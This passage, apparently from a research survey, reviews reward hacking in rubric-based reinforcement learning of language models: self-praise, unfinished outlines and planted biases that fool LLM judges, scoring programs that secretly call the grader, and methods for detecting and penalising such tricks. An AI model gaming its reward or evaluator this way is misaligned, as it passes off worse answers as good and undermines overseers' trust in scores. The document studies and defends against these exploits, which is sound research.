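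For open-ended questions, K2 is both the policy and the judge. It writes several answers, and then, in the role the team calls the critic, it compares them in pairs and ranks them. The critic's instructions include general rubrics on clarity, conversation and objectivity, as well as rubrics that annotators wrote for particular contexts. They also include two "prescriptive" rubrics, which the team added with the aim of eliminating reward hacking:

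- **Initial Praise:** An answer "must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question", such as "Good question!"
- **Explicit Justification:** This item names any passage that "explains why the response is good" or points out its success in meeting the request. The item distinguishes this from simply describing the content.

Initial Praise is phrased as a prohibition, while Explicit Justification only describes a fault, so the critic has to infer that it is unwelcome. The general rubric on objectivity overlaps with both because it also discourages flattery and commentary on the conversation itself.

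A ranking has no points, so neither item has a weight, and the previous section's break-even condition can't be calculated for this system. The team can designate some rubrics as mandatory, but K2 may still weigh them against its "internal priors". If one answer is thorough and boastful and another is thin and modest, the outcome depends on how the critic weighs boastfulness against thinness in that comparison. The team also keeps updating the critic during training on tasks with checkable answers. This might help it recognise new versions of an exploit, but the same item can then have a different effect later in the run.

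Moonshot AI handles other exploits by means other than these two items. To limit padding, it sets a token budget for each type of task, then cuts off and penalises answers that exceed it. The team reports that the budget made answers significantly more concise. A separate judge checks for sentences with factual claims that the supplied context doesn't support, and its verdicts also serve as a reward. The team published no comparison with and without the prescriptive rubrics, so the model's strong benchmark results aren't evidence that the rubrics helped.

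### Side effects at Moonshot AI

Of the three teams, only Moonshot AI discusses the harm that its items might do. It warns that its rubrics may favor answers that "appear confident and assertive" even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. It attributes this to the general rubric on clarity, which calls for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice, and to the prescriptive rubrics, which the team describes as prohibiting self-assessments, disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong".

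Neither prescriptive rubric, as published, mentions disclaimers or hedging. The published versions may be shortened, or the critic may read the rubrics broadly and count any remark about the answer's reliability as self-assessment. If the critic does the latter, its false alarms would fall mostly on one honest habit, which a policy can learn to drop.

In the runner example from the introduction, the policy might write "I can't examine your knee, so I may be wrong about the cause. See a physiotherapist if it isn't better in two weeks." The first sentence is about the answer, but it is useful to the runner. If the critic penalises it as self-assessment, a version that confidently diagnoses runner's knee will rank higher. The item would then have replaced a harmless compliment with a medical overstatement, which is worse.

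Moonshot AI presents this side effect as a possibility and has not published a measurement of it. Its published results include tests of factual accuracy and faithfulness to source documents, but no test of whether the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. The team proposes handling uncertainty in a more fine-grained way in later versions. For a hand-written criterion, this would mean adding an explicit exception, such as "Don't penalise an answer for stating what it doesn't know."

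### A defense rubric written from high-scoring answers

Of the three accounts, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the patching cycle described in the introduction. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on instruction following, creative writing and empathetic conversation, drawing on a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. They trained in stages, starting with a few abilities, and saw reward hacking mainly in the early stages, when the model quickly learned to exploit specific criteria.

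Huang and colleagues examined rollouts from the early runs that had anomalously high rewards and sorted the tricks into recurring types. They used these types to write a Reward Hacking Defense Rubric, which they left out of the initial training and applied in every later stage.

The defense rubric is a long prompt to a language model. It asks for verdicts on two features, opening praise of the user's question and self-evaluation. For opening praise, the judge isolates the first sentence and checks that it is both about the question and complimentary. "This is a great question" counts, and "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't. For self-evaluation, the judge looks for three patterns:

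- a phrase such as "this response is", followed by a word of praise
- a passage that begins with "Note:" or an asterisk and praises the answer's completeness, structure or sources
- praise of the answer under a bold label such as "Tone:"

The judge must also quote the offending text so a person can check each verdict quickly. An answer flagged for either feature scores zero, whatever its other merits.

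Huang and colleagues call this a deterministic filter, but a language model applies it and can make mistakes. The detailed patterns should cause fewer false alarms than a general instruction about "weird artifacts" would, but they should also miss more unusual phrasings. For example, "Any coach would be happy to hand you this plan" is self-praise but matches none of the three patterns. A truthful note that an answer follows current medical guidelines could match the second pattern, and the answer would then lose its whole reward.

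As evidence, Huang and colleagues report a "marked increase in training stability". The defense rubric reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, which allowed longer runs. The team publishes no exploit rates and no reward curves for the comparison. They mention ablation studies for every set of rubrics before its use in training, but the ablation they publish is about a conflict between creative tasks and instruction following.

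Other changes could also explain the greater stability. The team introduced the defense rubric with the later training stages, which had different tasks and used rubrics written for individual questions. Between stages, the team also discarded training prompts on which the model already scored very highly. This was meant to remove prompts from which the model had little left to learn, but it would also remove many on which the model had learned to cheat. To isolate the effect of the defense rubric, the team would have to run the same later stage with and without it.

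The team's overall results do not settle the matter either, because any part of the training could have caused the changes. The trained model's average over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.29 to 70.50. Its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, fell from 83.55 to 81.70.

One of the team's examples shows a fault that the defense rubric doesn't cover. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model answered that it has no personal experiences and offered to help the user explore the question. The trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. This account is invented, but the defense rubric would pass it because the answer contains neither opening praise nor self-evaluation. Huang and colleagues present the answer as successful control of style, and a user who wanted a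 story might agree.

### Comparing the three

| | He and colleagues | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Target of the added items | Self-evaluation, cut-off answers | Opening praise, self-justification | Opening praise, self-evaluation |
| Form | Two yes-or-no questions in every rubric | Two rules for a critic that ranks answers | Separate prompt with listed patterns |
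| Effect of a violation | Reward of 0 | Lower rank, at the critic's discretion | Reward of 0 |
| Evidence for the items | Ablation with one published example | None | Remarks on training stability |
| Exploit rate before and after | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Three companies with different models and different rewards all decided that they had to forbid self-praise, which suggests that language model judges are generally vulnerable to it, not just those in one team's setup. The teams weren't entirely independent, since He and colleagues cite both earlier reports. But He and colleagues also describe seeing the exploit in their own early experiments, so they didn't simply copy a precaution.

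All three teams targeted exploits that are easy to recognise by their wording. None of the added items covers keyword lists or false claims about the subject, even though Mahmoud and colleagues found that incorrect claims increased during training. Perhaps these exploits didn't occur, but a person reading a sample of answers will notice "this is a perfect response" at once and may have to spend an hour with a medical textbook to find a false statistic. So hand-written items will tend to cover whatever the reader can spot quickly.

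Even self-praise is only partly covered. In the runner example, the phrases "explains how to cut back your running" and "sets out the best strengthening exercises" in the exploiting answer mostly describe content that isn't there. Moonshot AI's item exempts sentences that describe the content, and the patterns in Huang and colleagues' prompt require a word of praise. The policy could delete "complete" and "best" and keep nearly all the text that deceives a lenient judge. The broader wording used by He and colleagues might catch this version, although a short description is hardly "very verbose".

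Each team describes one set of added items and no later revision, and none reports whether its policy then found new phrasings or moved to another exploit. The longer runs that Huang and colleagues describe are weak evidence that no equally obvious exploit replaced the first. But the team was watching for jumps in reward, so it could have missed an exploit that raised the reward gradually.

### What is missing from such reports

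Teams are more likely to publish a criterion that seemed to help than one that failed or made the model worse. Technical reports are also meant to present a model in a good light, so their writers have little reason to list discarded criteria. Three successes out of three are therefore weak evidence of how often adding a criterion works. The reports are better evidence that the exploit occurs in industrial training and that a team can add a criterion against it without ruining the run.

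Any of the three teams could have measured the exploit with little effort by searching saved rollouts from before and after the change for telltale phrases, as Wang, Shi and colleagues did in their experiment. A fall in flagged phrases would still be ambiguous, because the policy might have found new wording. The regrading by Wang, Shi and colleagues helps with this because their judge also had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and an answer that only describes missing content has no such text. To catch new wording, a team would have to regrade a sample of unflagged answers too.

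A team would also need to check whether an added item improved the answers or only removed a visible symptom. It could train one policy with the item and one without, then compare their answers using the rubric-free method that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which covers five aspects of quality. This would also have directly tested Moonshot AI's concern about overconfidence.

Selecting high-reward answers to read, as Huang and colleagues did, becomes less useful as exploits spread. After 600 steps in Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment, the rubric gave full marks to all eight answers to a question in 41.2% of groups. A team sorting by rubric score at that point would have found many answers tied at the top, and the scores would not have shown which to read first. Teams can avoid this problem by reading samples early, while an exploiting answer still stands out from its group.

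The more recent industry reports that Shan and Shao surveyed are harder to assess because they often document their criteria only in part. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't tell whether a team has penalised self-praise, let alone whether the penalty had side effects like those Moonshot AI describes.

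## Studies of how new exploits are found

A team can penalize an exploit only after someone notices it, so the speed of inspection limits the speed of patching. Ant Group's team found its exploits by reading answers with unusually high rewards. A theoretical argument supports looking there, and several experiments have tested how well different search methods work.

### Why errors among top-scoring answers matter most

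In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked which errors in a reward do the most harm. They start from a common training objective that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is scaled by a coefficient, β, so a smaller β means stronger training. The policy that best meets this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1.0 is 2.7 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.9, and about 150 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5.

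Zhang and colleagues then assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers varies evenly between 0 and 1, and that a flawed reward only shuffles the scores among the answers. If q(u) is the true quality of the answers that receive the score u, the trained policy's average quality is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ β(e^(1/β) − 1).

This is a weighted average in which the weight grows exponentially with the score. When β is 0.1, the top tenth of scores determines 63% of the result and the bottom half determines less than 1%. The table applies the formula to a faultless reward and two faulty ones.

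| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Reverses the order of the best tenth | 0.890 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| Reverses the order of the other nine tenths | 0.642 | 0.842 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

Errors in scoring ordinary answers do more harm than errors in scoring the best ones when training is gentle. Under strong training, a reward that misjudges all but the best tenth of answers works almost perfectly, while one that misjudges only the best tenth makes the policy worse as training continues.

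The formula describes an ideal end point, not an actual GRPO run. It weights each answer by the score it receives, whether or not the answer deserves that score. The runner's self-praising answer matters because a lenient judge gave it 1.0. This is a reason to read the answers that the rubric scores highest, which may be very different from the answers an expert would call best.

### Refining a rubric by comparing strong answers

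Zhang and colleagues turned the argument into a method for improving rubrics before training. GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric from the question alone. Answers from a pool of strong models are scored with this rubric, and GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to reflect the differences between them. The full version repeats this several times with a varied pool of 16 answers. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included criteria for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis and a note on other nerves that the clot might affect. The two answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

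The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the share of pairs of good answers that the rubric ranked in the same order as GPT-4.1, counting ties as wrong.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance | Good pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
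| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% |

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, to keep disagreements between two models out of the comparison. The win rates therefore partly measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores, which also rose, are a better check because physicians wrote those rubrics. In longer runs, policies trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the refined rubrics improved for much longer but eventually declined too.

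The method is poorly suited to finding exploits. Only 6.6% of the revisions introduced penalties or prohibitions, and more than half of those came from the weaker model's answers. No answer in the pool came from a policy trained against the rubric, so there was probably little self-praise or keyword stuffing to find. In *CARE*, the researchers criticize rubrics refined before training because they stay fixed while the policy's answers change. They compare the policy's own highest-scoring rollout with a reference answer, and they examine only the items the judge marked as met, since a policy can't have exploited an item it failed. They argue that without the reference, a judge would miss new exploits and flag some legitimate answers.

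### Planting a known bias in the judge

To test a method of finding exploits, researchers need to know when the exploit began, which ordinary training runs don't reveal. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted an exploit in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is the first judge's score (the "clean score"), plus 0.5 if the feature is present. An answer with a clean score of 0.5 can therefore earn 1.0 by praising itself, as much as a flawless answer that doesn't.

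The team trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. They planted four biases in separate runs on each dataset: preferences for certain words, a warm closing, a rigid three-part format and self-praise.

They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which two measurements, smoothed over five steps, both exceed their thresholds. One is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score. The other is the share of answers with a reward of at least 0.99 that contain the feature, which they detect with simple text patterns. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest as its range.

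| Planted bias | Dataset | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

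The policy never exploited the bias in the other two runs, which used a warm closing on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that these features are so rare in such answers that the policy would have needed longer to come across them.

They call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability. To explain why it differed between runs, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, so its odds among successful answers were about half those among unsuccessful ones. Ordinary training was therefore discouraging self-praise while the bonus encouraged it. Features with higher odds ratios tended to produce earlier hacking, although the order isn't exact and the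 table contains only six runs. A larger bonus also led to earlier hacking. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for certain words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70.

Exploitability is how quickly a trick spreads through the policy's answers after the policy finds it. In five of the six runs, the trick's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which was also the hardest for Qwen3-4B to produce on request. The model succeeded in 66% of 300 attempts, compared with 95% for self-praise and 100% for the preferred words. The format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, regardless of the bonus size.

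Self-praise doesn't always appear late. He et al. at Meta saw it early in their experiments, with a much larger model and a judge that had its own weaknesses. In CHERRL, self-praise did the most damage. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the model's strict score was 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, the self-praising model scored slightly higher than the original, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

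### An agent that reads training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built an agent to find when the exploit began, without being told which bias they had planted. It receives the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards from every step, but not the clean scores or the bonus. It can read samples, count phrases and run its own code. In successful searches, it compared early and late answers, guessed what the trick was, measured how often the trick appeared at several steps, and searched more closely around the steps where it became more common.

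The team compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The errors below are in training steps, summed over the six runs.

| Detector | Total distance from the onset | Total distance outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
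| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217, over the three runs it detected | 172 | 3 |

The best version was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the three-part format, which the agent placed at step 383 instead of 301, still within the range. The fixed monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, even when given the scores. It examined each step separately, and a polite closing line looks harmless without a comparison to answers from 300 steps earlier.

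The agent read the complete logs after training had ended, so it could use answers from step 600 to decide when a trick had begun. These errors therefore don't show how late it would detect a trick during a live run. It would then have to recognise the trick from much weaker evidence, which the team didn't test. They also evaluated the agent only on the six runs with hacking and left out the two without it, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have many.

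Describing an exploit correctly is also more useful for patching it than dating it. The agent with Qwen3.5-plus dated the preference for certain words on HealthBench to within five steps, but labelled it "length inflation", although its evidence included the phrase "feel free". A penalty for length would have left "feel free to ask" in place. It labelled the warm closing "meta-commentary padding". Claude Code with Sonnet was less accurate about dates overall, but it described the same exploits as "feel-free-to-ask tail boilerplate" and "conversational-close injection", which are much closer to usable penalties. Wang, Hao and colleagues published these labels for diagnosis and didn't score them.

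The agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly $0.05 at the prices the team paid, compared with about $1.55 for Claude Code with Sonnet or Opus. When the agent was allowed fewer searches, its estimates tended to shift towards the end of training, when the trick was obvious. In a separate trial with an older model, the agent read little besides the first and last steps and estimated that an exploit began at step 631 when it had begun at step 116.

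### Searching for phrases and regrading

Wang, Shi and colleagues used a simpler method, keyword screening, in the experiment that produced the self-praising physics answer. They searched for mentions of the rubric and for phrases in which an answer describes its own correctness, structure or length. At step 600, the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers. The training judge, Qwen3-32B, then regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to ignore mere claims. A final automatic check removed credit if the judge's supporting quote was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

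| Stage | Average score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.8297 |
| After regrading | 0.4224 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.4040 |

The flagged answers lost an average of 0.57. Nearly all of the drop came from the regrading, so the quotation check added little once the judge had been told what to look for. Some deductions may have been wrong, since the same model made both sets of judgments and the new instruction could have made it too strict. The experiment's second policy was first trained with on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own answers while a larger model with access to the rubric guided its word choices. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged few of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

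By then, the scores were little help in choosing which answers to read. All eight rollouts received full credit on 41.2% of questions (about 211 of 512), so nearly 1,700 answers tied for the top score. A reader looking for exploits would do better to sample the tied answers at random than to sort by score.

Keyword lists missed the exploit in the separate run that produced answer outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the policy wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" and "Discuss the performance implications" without carrying them out, and the judge gave the answer 30 out of 30 points. Detecting these outlines required a new rule, which flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with such instructions. By step 896, it flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule also flags some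 legitimate advice, since a good answer to "How do I prepare for an interview?" may consist of instructions.

A keyword list catches only known tricks, because someone has to notice a trick before writing a rule for it. Wang, Shi and colleagues avoided relying on phrases by regrading every answer in their small evaluation sets. Their instructions to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, described five kinds of trick: addressing the evaluator, certifying one's own work, listing a plan without carrying it out, copying keywords and padding. They also told the judge not to penalise hallucinations (invented facts), because the purpose was to catch answers that omit content the rubric asks for. Unsupported assertions would therefore pass.

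### What people find by reading

There is little evidence about how well people detect exploits in rubric training. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a known exploit. Five team members labelled 120 answers from four runs as showing no exploit, a weak one or a dominant one, without seeing the training step or the reward. All five agreed on 85 answers, at least three agreed on every answer, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. This shows that people can apply a description of an exploit consistently, which is reassuring for anyone who writes a penalty item. But the labellers were told which exploit to look for in each case, so the test doesn't show that they would have found it without the description.

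Outside rubric training, researchers have found tricks they weren't looking for. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents on a strategy game with a small reward for each message. Automated analysis showed that the agents were sending duplicate messages, as expected. When the researchers read the logs, they were surprised to also find duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), researchers read computer-generated scheduling programs and found that some secretly called the scoring code to pick their best result. These programs usually scored more than 0.015, while legitimate ones scored about 0.01 at most, so the researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015. Rubric training has no equivalent cutoff because a legitimate answer can also score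 1.0.

People can't read every sample, so they usually let software choose which ones to read. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating by coding agents, a full review was infeasible, so human reviewers confirmed the cases that automatic detectors flagged and spot-checked the rest. This saves time, but the reviewers mostly see what the detectors already recognise. Language models that replace human readers can also miss exploits. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), models often failed to flag a cheating program because the user in the transcript had accepted it. A model reading rubric answers could make a similar mistake and believe what an answer says about itself.

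The sample size also limits what a reader can find. If 1% of answers contain an exploit, a random sample of 32 has a 28% chance of including at least one example and a 0.4% chance of including at least three, which is roughly the number a reader would need to see a pattern. At 15%, the lowest share that counts as hacking in CHERRL, the chance of at least three examples is 88%. Reading only high-scoring answers improves these odds while the exploit is rare. Wang, Hao and colleagues advise auditors not to read only the latest high-scoring answers. An auditor who suspects an exploit should count how often it appears at widely spaced training steps, then read closely around the steps where the count rises.

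### Cost, delay and blind spots

A search for exploits can limit the damage only if it runs during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 32 randomly chosen rollouts every five steps and look for habits among those that scored above their group's average. In a counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when nothing penalised it. With the method in place, the share grew in the same way until the method added a penalty for it. The main reward came from a model trained on human preferences, not a rubric, but the delay would be similar with a rubric. The delay is partly due to the exploit itself, because one reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless and the habit becomes suspicious only when many replies share it. The team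 also required evidence from at least two groups before accepting a penalty, which reduces false alarms but delays the response to a rare exploit.

Comparing the training judge with a stronger second judge can reveal exploits without relying on specific phrases. *Rubric Dropout* regraded a fixed set of test questions every 20 steps and tracked the gap between the two judges' scores. The researchers looked for a growing gap, since a judge that is always slightly generous produces a constant one. They also recorded the share of items that only the training judge credited. A growing gap signals a problem but doesn't identify it, so someone still has to read the disputed items to write a penalty.

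| Method | Cost | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads high-scoring answers | Hours of reading, more for technical subjects | Until the next reading | Rare tricks and errors outside the reader's expertise |
| Keyword search and regrading | A text search and one judge call per flagged answer | Very short for a known trick | Any trick not on the list |
| Regrading every answer with a warning | At least one extra judge call per answer | Very short for a known trick | Tricks that the warning doesn't describe |
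| Stronger second judge | Regrading a test set at intervals | Up to 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout*, plus the time for a gap to appear | Faults that no rubric item covers |
| Agent reading complete logs | About $0.05 per run in CHERRL | Unknown for live training | Tricks without a visible pattern |
| Model reading rollouts during training | Regular calls to a large model | Until the trick is common enough to notice | Rare tricks and plausible false claims |

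The methods work best together. When the gap between judges' scores grows, someone can read the answers the judges disagree on and describe the exploit. That description can then be used to write both a penalty item for the rubric and a keyword search that measures how widespread the exploit has become.

This still leaves exploits with no telltale phrase. A second, stronger judge can help catch an unsupported claim if a rubric item asks for evidence and that judge refuses to credit an invented statistic. But if no item covers the claim, both judges will ignore it and the gap between their scores won't change. Frequency counts won't help either, because answers about knees and solid-state drives would contain different false statements. Wang, Hao and colleagues could test whether their agent finds such exploits by rewarding confident but unsupported claims in CHERRL. All four of their planted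 biases leave a recognisable mark on the text, so the agent's accuracy so far is very weak evidence of how well it would find exploits that don't.

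## Measurements of trained models whose rubrics contain few penalties

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published two kinds of measurements. They regraded answers with a stronger judge to find credits a policy didn't deserve, and had the same judge compare answers without a rubric, which can reveal faults that no item mentions. Their rubrics contained very few items that penalized faults, so the results show what happens to a policy when nobody has patched the rubric against exploits.

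### Four runs and two judges

The four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on RubricHub, a public collection of questions with machine-written rubrics. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions. In each field, one run had a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other had a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the majority of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92.1% in both fields.

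The team also compared the judges with human experts, who had marked about 3,200 items as passed or failed in each field. The comparison used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong judge scored about 80 in both fields. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this test, the strong judge is about as accurate as the panel members, so its disagreements with the panel are weaker evidence of exploitation than the weak judge's are.

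### The exploitation rate

As training proceeds, the judge credits items that it previously refused. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited items that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 20 items and the panel unanimously rejects 13, the rate is 65%. The rule is conservative because it does not count an item if even one panel member accepts it.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it had no upward trend. When two larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the medical task under the weak judge, their rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, although they earned more reward from the panel than the small model did. A policy's greater ability to answer honestly therefore doesn't prevent the problem.

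The starting level of 39% mostly reflects the judge's ordinary mistakes. The panel gave the untrained model about 0.25 in medicine. If a quarter of the items were truly met, GPT-4o-mini would credit 28.5%, because it wrongly credits 10.3% of all items and wrongly denies credit for 6.8%. That means 36% of its credits would be wrong before any training. Training adds the rise above 39%, which could come from the policy finding more exploits, running out of real improvements, or both, since either raises the share of new credits that are undeserved.

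The judge's own scores did not reveal this. The team graded HealthBench separately with GPT-4.1. The score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the team's text gives the loss as a quarter, which doesn't match its table). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450.

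### A warning signal that needs no second judge

The self-internalization gap uses only the policy's own probabilities. The team samples an answer from the policy given a question and its rubric, then calculates the answer's log-probability with and without the rubric in the prompt. The gap is the log-probability without the rubric minus the log-probability with it, so it rises as the policy relies less on the rubric. In the runner example, a policy that can see the rubric will name a warning sign. If training is working, it should become more likely to name one without the rubric.

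In the medical runs under the weak judge, the gap peaked at the same step as the panel's reward for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps earlier for the largest policy. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The correlation between the gap and the panel's reward ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 across the four main runs.

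The signal would fail if the answers written with the rubric in view also got worse, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked them. The panel's scores for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, while the trained policy never scored above 0.38 without it. So the model could already meet most of the rubric criteria, and its main weakness was choosing what to include.

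A team patching a rubric can use the gap to decide when to stop and inspect the answers, but the gap doesn't identify the exploit. It also measures progress towards the rubric, so it misses faults that the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training in both fields, while judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

### Judge errors that stay the same

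The proportions of the three families of wrong credits described earlier barely changed over training, even as the exploitation rate rose under the weak judge. The policy seems to have elicited the same kinds of mistakes more often rather than new kinds.

That is encouraging for patching, because a team can rewrite rubric items against a stable list of errors before training starts. The rewritten items below are illustrations.

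| Family of error | Share of wrong credits | Item that invites the error | Rewritten item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound requirement partly met | 36.0% | "Names a strengthening exercise and says how often to do it" | One item for the exercise and another for the frequency |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | "Explains why the runner should cut back" | "States that the joint needs time to recover" |
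| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | "Names a warning sign that calls for a doctor" | "Names swelling, locking or being unable to bear weight" |

None of these rewrites adds a penalty. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics automatically, includes the first rewrite as a rule and splits requirements with independent parts into separate criteria. It also warns that an item can reward made-up content if the judge checks only whether content is present. For example, "Gives the recovery rate for step-ups" would credit an invented figure and mark down an answer stating that there is no reliable one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead reduces the judge's role by having programs check whatever they can and showing the model judge only the evidence it needs for each item.

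However, this stability applies only to the logical structure of the errors. To classify them, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on each, under an instruction to leave out all content and describe only the logical structure of the failure. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. A policy that switched from self-praise to unfinished outlines could fool the judge in the same logical way each time, and the classification would record no change. The results therefore support rewriting items to target kinds of judge error, but they give no evidence that the policy's wording stays the same, which matters for a penalty aimed at particular phrases.

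### What the rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much the panel's preference depends on the rubric, using 500 questions and the medical policy trained under the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel's three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it, and on 8 it did the opposite.

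In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five aspects and on overall quality. The team repeated the exercise on HealthBench questions.

| Rating without the rubric | RubricHub, before | RubricHub, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
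| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

To explain the reversal, the team used a language model to classify all 12,956 items in the 500 rubrics. Presence-based items carried 90.2% of the weight, more than half of it for specific factual statements. Absence-based items, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither class. Over training, the share of presence-based items that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, grew fastest, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

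When multiplied by the weights, these changes added about 13.4 points to the average score for the presence-based items and subtracted less than 0.2 for the absence-based items. If the trained policy had violated every absence-based item that the untrained model satisfied, it would have lost 4.4 points and still scored about 9 points higher than the untrained model.

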